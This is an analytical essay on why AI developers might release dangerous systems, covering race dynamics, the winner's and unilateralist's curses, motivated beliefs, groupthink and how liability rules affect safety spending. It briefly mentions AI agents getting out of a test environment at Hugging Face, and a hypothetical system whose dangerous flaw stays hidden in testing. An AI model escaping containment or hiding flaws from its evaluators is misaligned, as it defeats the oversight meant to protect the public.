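All these arguments depend on what a developer expects his rivals to do. Suppose the developer in the worked case is wrong, and his rivals would have stayed out if he had. He thinks he is adding one point of risk when he is adding ten. His mistake is about other people, and accurate information about them would stop him, because he would refuse the true risk to protect his own life. This means he is not content to leave the harm to others. The belief diagnosis doesn't fit him either, because he has not underestimated how dangerous the technology is.

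Fear of a shared catastrophe may have helped take one side out of the race to build the atomic bomb while the other continued. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoir that Hitler decided against an atomic weapons programme partly because his physicists could not promise that the chain reaction would stop. Speer's memoir is not the most reliable source.

Better information about rivals won't always make a race safer. Tan expects reliable monitoring to help while both players are years from AGI, since neither would need to fear a sudden defeat. But a trailing player that learned its rival was about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system to try to get there first.

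A developer can also be wrong about whose system is safer. Tan extends his model to players who each think their own system is less likely to cause a catastrophe than the rival's. Going first then has an extra benefit, which he calls the "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. In the earlier example, a developer who puts its own risk at 20% and the rival's at 21% gains a premium of 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would go first for almost any prize.

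The premium grows with D, so the people who are most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves slightly more than their rivals. They may be right, because going first reduces the danger if the rival is more careless and will deploy. But several heads of AI companies have justified their work in roughly this way, and two rivals cannot each be safer than the other. A developer who estimates its own risk correctly but exaggerates the rival's will race for no good reason, even though it has not underestimated any danger.

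### Judging that the benefits are worth it

Some people might accept a high risk because they expect so much from success, without misjudging either the technology or their rivals. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a patient with a fatal heart condition may sensibly choose, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

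His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) now with never launching it. Without it, the average person can expect to live another 40 years. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

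(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

The acceptable risk falls sharply once waiting is an option. In Bostrom's next model, safety research gradually reduces the risk, but about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes each year. If a year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the best choice under his formula is to wait until the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year would reduce the risk by almost two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die first and miss the benefits of a successful launch. If people care less about the distant future, at a discount rate of 3% a year, the acceptable risk is about 15%.

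A developer who accepted this reasoning could knowingly launch a system with a 15% chance of killing everyone and believe it was doing people a favour. It could estimate the risk accurately and take into account the harm to everyone now alive. Whether the risk is excessive depends on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out people not yet born. If their lives count too, extinction becomes a far greater loss and a long delay does relatively little harm. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he emphasises that the best timing overall depends on important factors he has not covered, and the paper endorses no particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

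Bostrom's surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A patient chooses an operation for himself, while a developer would be choosing for eight billion people with different interests. Bostrom recognises that old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. Under his formula, with the same rate of safety progress and no discounting, a person with a 10% chance of dying in the next year should accept a launch risk of about 48%, and a person with a 0.5% chance should accept only about 4%.

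People's incentives can differ even when a catastrophe would kill everyone. An ageing executive who hopes that superintelligence will save his life has reason to accept a risk that most young people should refuse. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept even higher risks.

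## How sincere developers can underestimate the risk

The founder of the confident company would stop if she knew the real odds, because a catastrophe would ruin her. She may be honest, intelligent and no more prone to error than her competitors. If several developers each estimate the risk and the least worried one releases first, the public is exposed to the consequences of that developer's mistake, even if the average estimate was sensible.

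### The least worried developer goes first

Oil companies faced this problem at auctions. Suppose several companies bid for the right to drill the same piece of seabed, which is worth the same to all of them. Their geologists are right on average, but some estimate too high and others too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, so it tends to pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971, after noticing how little the industry was earning in the Gulf of Mexico.

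The evidence reviewed in *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) supports their suspicion fairly well. Of 1,223 drilling leases issued in the Gulf between 1954 and 1969, 62% were dry and only 22% made a profit. Under the different assumptions of a second analysis of the same sales, the companies would have made money overall. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less, and Texaco should have cut its bids by a factor of nearly seven.

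In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to decisions that affect everyone. In their model, any of several agents can start a project alone. Each wants to do so only if the project is good for the world, but judges its value with some random error. The project goes ahead if even one agent judges it good, so harmful projects go ahead too often. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. Austin reportedly expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

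If one agent has a chance m of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of N agents will do so is

1 − (1 − m)^N

Suppose the agents are neither selfish nor biased, and the project's harm is as large as one standard deviation of their errors. Each agent's chance of going ahead, m, is then about 16%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

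AI developers' errors in estimating a small probability are easier to describe as multiples. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of catastrophe, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose also that the developers' estimates are unbiased in logarithms, so an estimate ten times too low is as likely as one ten times too high. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, about two-thirds of the estimates lie between 0.2% and 20%.

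The lowest of five such estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the best estimate. Ten to the power of 1.16 is about 15, so the least worried developer understates the risk about 15-fold and puts it at 0.14%. With ten developers, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations below, so the least worried developer understates the risk about 35-fold and puts it at 0.06%.

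An error of this size can keep a liability law from deterring a dangerous release. In the worked example, the developer stood to gain $20 billion from a release that could do $10 trillion of harm. The least worried of five developers, who puts the chance of that harm at 0.14%, would expect full liability to cost about $14 billion and would still go ahead.

The result depends heavily on how much estimates vary. According to Thaler, the highest serious bid for an oil lease was commonly five to ten times the lowest, and occasionally a hundred times. If the highest of five developers' estimates of AI risk were typically ten times the lowest, the least worried developer would estimate the risk at about a third of its true level. Published estimates of AI risk vary far more, from practically zero to above 90%.

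A 15-fold error is also too high an estimate when several companies go ahead. If the three least worried of five developers release their systems, their risk estimates are typically about 3.6 times too low. But selection may begin long before any release. If only the less worried half of qualified people were willing to build advanced AI, their estimates would already be about six times too low when they started work.

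### Shared errors and deliberate caution

The calculation so far treats the developers' errors as independent, which they are unlikely to be. AI researchers read the same papers, run similar tests and move between the same few companies. If their estimates are correlated, the least worried developer is closer to the rest:

| Number of developers | Understatement by the least worried if errors are independent | If the correlation is 0.5 | If the correlation is 0.9 |
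|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 5 | 15-fold | 6.6-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 10 | 35-fold | 12-fold | 3.1-fold |

These figures are averages over cases in which the group errs high and cases in which it errs low. Correlated errors make selection less harmful, but they also mean that agreement within the group is weaker evidence that its estimate is right. At a correlation of 0.9, the whole group could easily be wrong by a factor of nine in the same direction, and consulting more of its members would hardly help.

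Developers can also allow for the curse. A sensible bidder asks what the lease is probably worth if hers turns out to be the highest bid, and then bids less. A developer can likewise imagine that every competitor has examined the same system and declined to release it, and ask how dangerous it would then seem. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, express this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new information:

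P(V given that I decide) = P(I decide given V) × P(V) / P(I decide)

V is the true value of the project, and "I decide" means that everyone else has judged it less favourably. In their example, the values of possible projects vary about as much as the errors people make in judging them. If only one person could act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and if four could, at least 1 standard deviation. In the AI example, a developer who suspected that she was the least worried of five would multiply her estimate of the risk by about 15, which would bring 0.14% back to 2%.

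People are bad at this adjustment. Thaler describes an exercise in which students offered to buy a company worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its owners and 50% more to the buyer. The owners knew the true value and accepted only offers that covered it. An offer of $60 succeeds only when the shares are worth between $0 and $60 to the owners, or $30 on average. The buyer pays $60 for shares worth an average of $45 to them, and so loses $15 on average. Every positive offer has an expected loss, yet over 90% of participants made one. When 69 business students repeated the exercise 20 times, with real money and feedback after each round, only five learned to stop making positive offers.

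Despite regularly bidding for contracts, managers of construction firms did no better than students in a laboratory auction. The researchers thought the managers relied on rules of thumb that worked in the building trade but did not transfer to an unfamiliar setting. AI developers have no rules of thumb from earlier AI catastrophes, but those who have read the published theory can make the adjustment.

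Outside institutions can also correct for optimists. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should normally pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch dangers. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he names future AI as a case of all three. Rare disasters are especially troublesome because data is scarce, so people rely on theoretical models and their estimates diverge.

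Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not be better off if past societies had always restrained lone actors, since many advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection to caution the centre of its case. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that older societies often deferred too much to authority. The historical record is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, since no later success could make up for extinction.

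A more serious problem for the belief diagnosis is that selection also favours bad incentives. The harm a developer expects to bear is q × s × H, so the first to release will tend to have a low estimate of the risk (q), a low share of the harm (s), or both. If q and s vary independently among five developers, each with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the first to release will typically have an estimate 6.6 times too low and a share 6.6 times below the norm. If developers hardly disagree about the danger but differ greatly in how much harm they would bear, the first to release will mostly be reckless developers who would bear little of it.

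### Why a safe record teaches so little

Developers who underestimate a common fault soon find out, so Trout expects AI companies to learn quickly about frequent accidents but not about rare catastrophes. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of ending in disaster. The chance that 20 releases in a row are safe is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A developer who initially thought the true risk was equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should lower her confidence in the 1% figure only from 50% to 45% after those 20 safe releases.

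Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how much a clean record can prove. After n safe trials, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is about 3/n. The bound is the risk, h, at which such a long run of luck would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − h)^n = 0.05

For small h, the left-hand side is close to e^(−hn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, hn must be about 3.

After 20 safe releases, the bound is about 15%, so the record alone cannot rule out a risk of one in ten. Getting the bound down to 1%, the break-even risk for society in the worked example, would take 300 safe releases. Supporting the confident founder's figure of one in a million would take three million.

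A company might answer that it has far more experience than this, because its system has held a billion conversations without a catastrophe. If each conversation were an independent trial, the bound would be three in a billion per conversation. A risk that high would make a catastrophe about 95% likely during the next billion conversations. The conversations also may not be independent trials. A system with a dangerous flaw that appears only in rare circumstances could behave well in all of them.

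The 3/n rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk, whereas each AI system tends to be more capable than the last. If the risk doubled with every release and reached 1% at the twentieth, there would be about a 98% chance of all 20 passing safely, because the early ones would be almost harmless. The next five would carry risks of 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe among them would be about 51%. A developer who looked only at the first 20 would forecast the next five very poorly. The safe flights before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger led to a similar mistake, although the shuttle was not becoming more powerful each time.

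Past releases have some value as evidence. The old record may even make the next system look more dangerous than it is, if safeguards improve faster than capabilities. Developers can also learn from lesser failures, which are much more frequent than catastrophes. For instance, they learned from the break-in at Hugging Face, rather than from a disaster, that agents could get out of a test environment. But to use a safe record as evidence about a new system, a developer needs some reason to think that the new system would fail in the same ways as the old ones.

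### Confidence in one's own skill

With so little feedback, a developer's estimate of the risk depends more on temperament. In the research that Trout reviews, optimists judge the average risk correctly but believe that their own is lower. Overconfident people are optimists who exaggerate their own skill, knowledge or prospects. Myopic people, by contrast, underestimate the average risk.

A developer who is optimistic about her own company's safety could accept AI experts' estimates of the overall risk and still release a dangerous system. She might think AI development has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, mostly because of other people's carelessness, but put her own company's contribution at one in a million. Her public warnings would be sincere. She may be right about her company, but at most half of all developers can be safer than the median one.

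Developers can also misjudge very small probabilities. People seem to sort chances into rough categories such as "it won't happen" and "it might". Trout notes that they either round a very small probability down to zero or give it far too much weight, and that worry makes them more likely to pay attention to it. A manager who treats a one in ten thousand chance of a $10 trillion harm as zero leaves out an expected cost of $1 billion.

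Trout argues that founders of technology start-ups are especially prone to these errors. The studies he cites describe them as unusually optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks. Only the first two traits are evidence of mistaken beliefs, since willingness to take risks is a preference. He attributes the pattern partly to venture capitalists, who look for a few enormous successes and so favour founders who attempt long shots. He also suspects that start-ups, being young, manage risk more by intuition than by careful analysis.

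The evidence on large firms is weaker. Most of the research Trout uses is about consumers or doesn't separate them from firms, although work on managers finds the same biases. He accepts that older firms in mature industries handle rare disasters better, at least where such disasters have already happened. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are older than the AI start-ups, but Trout points out that no company has more than a few years' experience with this technology. Trout works for an insurer and concludes that insurers could correct these biases, so it would be useful for someone who doesn't work for an insurer to assemble the same evidence.

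Size and expertise do not guarantee sound judgement. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, observe that oil companies fell victim to the winner's curse despite having expert staff and a great deal of money at risk. They report similar disappointments among American football teams that trade up for the first choice of new players. Company takeovers may be another example. Shareholders of the purchased company usually do well, while the buyer gains little or nothing. Thaler describes the economist Richard Roll's explanation that managers put too much trust in their own valuations and buy whenever these exceed the market price.

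The firms in these cases made mistakes even though they stood to lose their own money, so better incentives were not enough to prevent them. The cases are only indirect evidence about AI, however. Overpaying for a football player is very different from underestimating the risk of a catastrophe, and a large company usually has lawyers, security staff and directors who can object to a release. If any one of them can veto it, the decision depends on whoever is most worried. Bostrom and colleagues show that the curse then works in reverse, and good projects are blocked too often.

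### Worried founders and worried critics

A low estimate of the risk is one reason to go into AI, but someone who thinks the technology is very dangerous may also join a company to make it safer, or start one to keep more careless developers from taking the lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes such an argument to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants his company at the frontier so that it can influence the industry's safety standards. If enough people reason this way, developers as a group could be more worried than the average researcher.

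The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a historical example. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 he realised a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody, because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He had been right to fear the weapon, but he later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

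Worried people can also leave. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Whatever the reasons in that case, departures can make a company more optimistic without changing anyone's mind. Suppose five managers put the risk at 10% and five put it at 0.1%. If the first five resign, the average estimate falls from about 5% to 0.1%.

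An industry could therefore contain both very worried and very relaxed developers. The relaxed ones matter more if a single release can cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious could determine the outcome.

The public also hears from a selected group of critics. A person who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to spend a career warning about it, and journalists may prefer the most alarming quotation. Suppose ten developers and ten critics make estimates that are unbiased in logarithms, with the same factor-of-ten spread as before. The least worried developer's estimate will be about 35 times too low and the most worried critic's about 35 times too high, so the two will differ by a factor of roughly 1,200 even though neither group as a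 whole is biased. A large gap between a bold developer and a famous critic is therefore poor evidence that the developer, rather than the critic, is wrong.

Averaging experts' percentages can mislead even when the sample of experts is fair. If the best estimate is 1% and three experts say 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 1% but the average is 3.7%, because the 10% raises the average much more than the 0.1% lowers it.

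A better benchmark for developers would be the median estimate of well-informed people chosen without regard to their opinions. Bostrom and colleagues similarly favour majority votes because a vote in effect follows the median and ignores extreme views. They add that a vote among those able to carry out a project may leave out people who decided early that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. In AI, such a vote would leave out researchers who could have founded a company but did not because they thought it too dangerous.

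## How incentives can produce mistaken beliefs

Among ten honest developers, the least worried may be the one who made the largest random error, but financial incentives can bias all ten estimates in the same direction. If people who would profit from a low risk tend to believe that the risk is low, the developer's estimate (q) depends partly on who keeps the gains and who bears the harm. Bad incentives would then be producing the mistaken belief, so the incentive and belief diagnoses would no longer be independent.

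A motivated belief is a sincere belief shaped by the benefit or comfort the believer would get from holding it. Suppose an engineer hears that next month's release will make her rich. She has learned nothing about whether the system is safe, so her estimate of the danger should not change. If it falls anyway, it has fallen because of the prospect of getting rich. *Priors and Desires* formalizes this with a model in which a change in payoffs changes people's beliefs even though the evidence stays the same.

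### Workers who come to think their trade is safe

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early theory of this kind in 1982. They started from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, higher wages attract workers to a hazardous industry, and the workers then persuade themselves that the job isn't hazardous, so they don't buy the safety equipment on sale. Yang (2025) describes the change as gradual, with workers getting used to the danger and caring less about safety rules.

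A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. A worker has a 1% chance each year of an injury that would cost her $100,000, so her expected annual loss is $1,000. At first no protection exists, so believing that the job is safe does her no harm and spares her worry. Then a guard that would prevent the injury goes on sale for $600 a year. If she knew the real risk, she would buy it and be $400 a year better off on average. But she has come to believe that the chance is 0.1%, which makes the guard worth only $100 a year to her, so she doesn't buy it. A law requiring the guard would help her, though she would probably complain about it. Akerlof and Dickens used their theory to justify this sort of government intervention.

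Something similar could happen at an AI company. People who joined when nobody could test for a certain danger may have stopped thinking about it, and they may see no reason to pay for a good test when someone invents one. The main difference is that the worker mostly endangers herself, while people at an AI company could endanger many others.

Studies of real workers support the theory only in part. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which the proportion who called their job dangerous rose with their industry's injury rate, starting from 24% in the safest industries. According to *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, workers in risky jobs often start without fully understanding the danger, learn about it from experience, and leave if the pay isn't worth it. That is nearly the reverse of what Akerlof and Dickens described. But Singleton (2024), in *Risk Perception,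 Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, found that among American workers who had not finished high school, opinions of the risk were almost unrelated to the actual death rate in their occupation. This would happen if people in the most dangerous jobs underestimated the danger, but poor information could explain it just as well as dissonance.

Workers could also rank jobs correctly by risk and still think all of them safer than they are. A logger who learns from experience has usually seen someone get hurt, but AI developers have no catastrophe to learn from, so a comforting belief about the risk of one could last much longer.

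### When colleagues share the losses

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when one person's denial spreads to others. In his model, everyone working on a joint project receives the same bad news about it. Each person can accept the news or put it out of mind. People enjoy looking forward to success, so denial brings some immediate comfort, but it also keeps a person working on something she ought to drop.

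Her colleagues' denial affects this choice by changing how bad the truth is. If a sports team is probably going to lose, teammates who refuse to admit it play harder, which improves everyone's prospects and makes the truth easier to face. If a bank is buying worthless assets, colleagues who refuse to admit it buy more of them, which makes the truth worse and increases the temptation to ignore it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. Unlike in ordinary herding, where people copy others who may know something they don't, nobody in the model learns anything from anyone else.

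This example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of his formulas, in which people never suspect themselves of wishful thinking. Ten colleagues will each gain $10,000 if their project is sound. If it is flawed and they all carry on, each will lose $10,000. If they all stop, nobody gains or loses anything. A tenth of each person's result depends on her own work and the rest on the other nine's work.

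Suppose news arrives that the project is flawed. Denying it costs any one of them $3,500, made up of $2,000 for the strain of ignoring the news, $500 for wasted effort, and $1,000 for the damage that her own work does to her. Suppose also that she values each dollar of improvement in her expectations at 20 cents. If her colleagues accept the news and stop, she will actually get nothing, but denial lets her expect $10,000. That comfort is worth $2,000 to her, less than the $3,500 cost, so she accepts the news and stops too. If her colleagues carry on, they will actually cost her $9,000. Expecting $10,000 instead is an improvement of $19,000, which is worth $3,800 to her, so she denies the news and carries on with them.

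The same ten people could therefore all be realists or all be in denial. If they are all in denial, each loses $10,000, though none of them would have fooled herself if her teammates had been realists.

Bénabou also finds that beliefs pass down a hierarchy. A manager's denial harms her staff far more than their denial harms her, so they tend to take their view of reality from her. This complicates the use of internal documents as evidence, because a hundred employees might sincerely write in private that the risk is tiny, and all of them might have got the idea from one founder.

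Bénabou argues that the organisations most at risk work with new and complex technology that is usually profitable but has a small chance of ending in disaster, and that their members can't easily leave. An AI company whose staff hold shares they cannot yet sell would fit this description well. He adds that the same optimism can be very useful while a company is small, but becomes dangerous when the stakes grow. This is a theory about what could happen. When he published it, no one had formally studied motivated beliefs across a whole firm, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries.

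### What happens when chance decides which side people are on

Experiments on individuals provide firmer evidence. In one series, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a mock lawsuit about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same material, predicted what a judge would award and tried to agree on a settlement. In a 1993 version with 160 participants, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $14,500 higher than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were about $17,700 higher (figures from Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, *Self-Persuasion*, 2021).

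A 1995 version showed that the difference came from knowing one's role while reading the case. Some participants learned their role before reading and others only afterwards. Those who knew their role beforehand disagreed more about what the judge would do, although they were paid for accuracy, and they settled less often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that people evaluate information selectively, in favour of their own side. They also report a similar bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

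Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). People who knew their role beforehand again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a statistical comparison of the two studies favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They nevertheless consider the replication successful. The average effect on the two measures of disagreement was about half the original. The evidence seems stronger for the direction of the bias than for its size.

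Students in a laboratory may also be easier to sway than people who argue for a living. Schwardmann and colleagues therefore went to four international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign debaters a side of a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. The 473 participants came from 58 countries and had debated for more than two years on average. Just before each debate, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For example, one debate was about whether to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement, and the matching statement gave the proportion of British people who thought that open borders had more disadvantages than advantages. Accurate estimates improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

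After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on opposite sides differed by about 7 percentage points in how likely they thought it was that facts favoring one side were true. They also differed by about 6 points in how likely they thought a given side was to win in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. Before the debate, the side they were on had hardly any effect on how they divided money between charities. Listening to the opposing arguments for an hour did not clearly narrow the gaps. Experienced debaters were only about half as biased as usual about the facts, but just as biased about which side was stronger.

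These effects are real but modest, about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Near the middle of the scale, a 7-point gap means that one side's odds are about 1.3 times the other's. If a developer's estimate shifted by the same factor, a 2% chance of catastrophe would become about 1.5%. That error is tiny compared with the 20-fold understatement in the earlier worked example. But the debaters had spent only 15 minutes on a randomly assigned side. Someone who has spent ten years building a company, and whose friends and wealth are all tied to it, may have shifted much further. Nobody can test this experimentally, so estimates of the bias among AI developers are largely guesswork.

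### Telling motivated belief from error and lying

If people are randomly assigned to sides and their beliefs then diverge, ordinary error can't explain the divergence. AI company executives aren't chosen at random, so those who give low estimates of risk may have held them before they took the job. A company could run a small test by randomly assigning some employees to prepare the case for a release and others to prepare the case against it, then asking all of them for a private estimate of the risk.

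Private bets help identify liars. Someone who publicly says the risk is negligible but knows better should bet on what he really thinks, whereas someone with a motivated belief bets on the comfortable answer and loses money, as the debaters did. Judges at the same competitions, who had no side to defend, answered the same questions somewhat better, and Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that self-persuasion cost a debater about €2 on a question with a €50 prize. Nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction, but developers could bet on smaller matters, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month. Such bets would not distinguish a motivated belief from an ordinary mistake, since both lose money.

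Avoiding information is more revealing, because someone who is merely mistaken has no reason to turn down information that is free and useful. In two experiments that Bénabou reviews, participants received evidence about how their intelligence ranked against other people's. They adjusted their beliefs too little to bad news and more accurately to good news, and a significant fraction paid not to learn their exact score. Neither bias appeared when the ranks were assigned at random and so implied nothing about the person. Outside the laboratory, many people refuse tests for HIV or inherited cancer risks even when the results are anonymous.

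A developer that turned down a cheap test of its system might be avoiding bad news in the same way. It might also be lying about the risk and worried that a written result would end up in court. If it turned down the test even with a guarantee that no outsider would see the result, a motivated belief would be more likely.

Motives can also push risk estimates upwards. The debaters' beliefs shifted towards whichever side they had to defend, so a person whose job is to warn about AI could talk herself into an estimate that is too high. Researchers may need a frightening problem to attract funding, insurers sell more cover to worried customers, and some critics think developers' own warnings are a kind of marketing. Bénabou mentions people who expect the worst to avoid disappointment, although he considers this less important in practice than the wish to hope.

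His theory also allows for collective fatalism, in which a group resigns itself to an outcome it could have changed. This could matter in an AI race, because a developer who wants to build a dangerous system will find it convenient to believe that rivals would build it anyway.

### If the reward changes

If a reward produced a mistaken belief, removing the reward may correct it. In the earlier worked example, full liability alone did not stop the developer, because the developer put the chance of catastrophe at only 0.1%. Suppose its managers had ignored bad test results because taking them seriously would only have caused them trouble. Under full liability they might read the results properly, or pay for better tests, and raise their estimate to 0.5%, which would be enough to stop them. The change in liability law would then have corrected both their incentives and their mistaken belief.

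Mistaken beliefs of this kind could take a long time to correct. When Schwardmann and colleagues questioned debaters again on the second day of a competition, about 80% of the bias in their factual beliefs remained, even though they had debated at least one unrelated motion in between. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the debaters still had to win and so still had a reason to persuade themselves. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side did receive higher scores.

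Heavier losses can even make denial more likely. Suppose the flawed project would have cost each of the ten colleagues $5,000 instead of $10,000. Denial would have cost each person $3,000, and its comfort in a team of deniers would have been worth only $2,900, so each would have faced the facts whatever the others did. Doubling the loss makes collective denial possible. Each extra dollar of loss adds 10 cents to what a person loses through her own work. It also adds 90 cents to the damage her colleagues do to her, and escaping the thought of that damage is worth 18 cents to her. If her own work determined half the result, each extra dollar would add 50 cents to what she loses through her own work and only 10 cents to the comfort of denial, so a heavier loss would lead her to face the facts.

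Applied to AI, this suggests that larger penalties would do most to make people realistic about the danger if they can stop a release themselves, as a chief executive can. An engineer who is one of thousands can do little to prevent the penalty but may lose her savings if it bankrupts the company, so a larger penalty could give her one more reason not to think about the danger. This is a theoretical prediction that nobody has tested on AI companies.

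Dickens, in *Crime and Punishment Again*, describes another mechanism with a similarly awkward result, in which severe punishment may leave people more likely to offend when an opportunity comes along. People who obey the law when punishments are mild need some other reason for their restraint, so they may persuade themselves that crime isn't worth it. Severe punishment is reason enough, so people who face it never form that belief. Likewise, a developer that delays a release voluntarily may convince itself that the delay was wise, while one that delays only because of its lawyers may go ahead as soon as they find a loophole.

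## What liability and taxes change under each explanation

Liability can restrain overconfident companies as well as those sheltered from the consequences of their risks, but its effect on overconfident companies depends on the kind of liability. One common legal rule makes moderately overconfident developers take exactly as much care as realistic ones. A government can also design a tax so that the developer's own opinion of the risk makes no difference.

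### How much care a developer takes

So far, developers have mostly had to choose between releasing a system and holding it back. They also choose how much to spend on making it safer, for example through testing, monitoring and security. Economists call this care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. If x is the spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident after that spending, and h is the harm, society wants the smallest possible value of

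x + p(x) × h

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and spending x million dollars on care reduces its probability to 1/x. Spending plus expected harm totals x + 10,000/x million dollars. This total is smallest when x is 100, which leaves a 1% chance of an accident and an expected harm of $100 million. Spending only $50 million would save $50 million but add $100 million of expected harm.

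Strict liability requires a party to pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under strict liability, a developer that estimates the risk accurately and can afford the damages has the same costs as society, so it spends $100 million on safety. A developer that thinks the risk is a quarter of its true size expects a total cost of x + 2,500/x, so it spends $50 million, and the probability of an accident doubles to 2%.

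Under a negligence rule, a developer pays damages only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose the court requires $100 million of care. A developer that thinks the risk is a third of its true size can spend $100 million and owe nothing. If it ignores the standard, the best it can do is spend $58 million on care and expect to pay another $58 million in damages, a total of about $115 million, so it complies. Only a developer that understates the risk more than fourfold expects to save money by taking less care than the court requires.

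| How far the developer understates the risk | Care and accident probability under strict liability | Care and accident probability under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $100 million, 1% | $100 million, 1% |
| Twofold | $71 million, 1.4% | $100 million, 1% |
| Threefold | $58 million, 1.7% | $100 million, 1% |
| Ninefold | $33 million, 3% | $33 million, 3% |
| Twentyfold | $22 million, 4.5% | $22 million, 4.5% |

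Negligence has this advantage because expected liability jumps from zero to the full amount as soon as care falls below the standard. A developer can badly misjudge the size of that jump and still want to avoid it. The advantage disappears beyond the fourfold limit, so the developer in the earlier worked example, who understated the risk twentyfold, would behave the same way under both rules.

A court could also correct the mistake by raising the damages. If a developer who understates the risk fourfold had to pay four times the harm, the errors would cancel and it would spend $100 million. This requires the court to know how wrong the developer is. Under strict liability, the same fourfold damages would make an accurate developer spend $200 million, and the waste would be as large as the loss from the original mistake. Under negligence, higher damages are much safer. An accurate developer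 would still spend only $100 million, since that is enough to escape liability, and fourfold damages would lead everyone who understates the risk by less than sixteenfold to spend that much too. Shavell adds that if courts sometimes misjudge how careful a company was, companies will take extra care to protect themselves, and higher damages will make that care excessive.

### The price of a fixed standard

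A court that applies strict liability only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine the best level of care and what the developer actually did, which is hard when experts disagree about how to make AI safe. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that negligence would only require AI companies to adopt well-established safety practices, and that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

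Suppose the court requires only established practice, which costs $50 million. Developers who underestimate the risk by up to sixteenfold will comply, and the most optimistic of them will spend more on safety than they would under strict liability. But a developer who estimates the risk accurately, and would have spent $100 million under strict liability, can now spend half as much and owe no damages.

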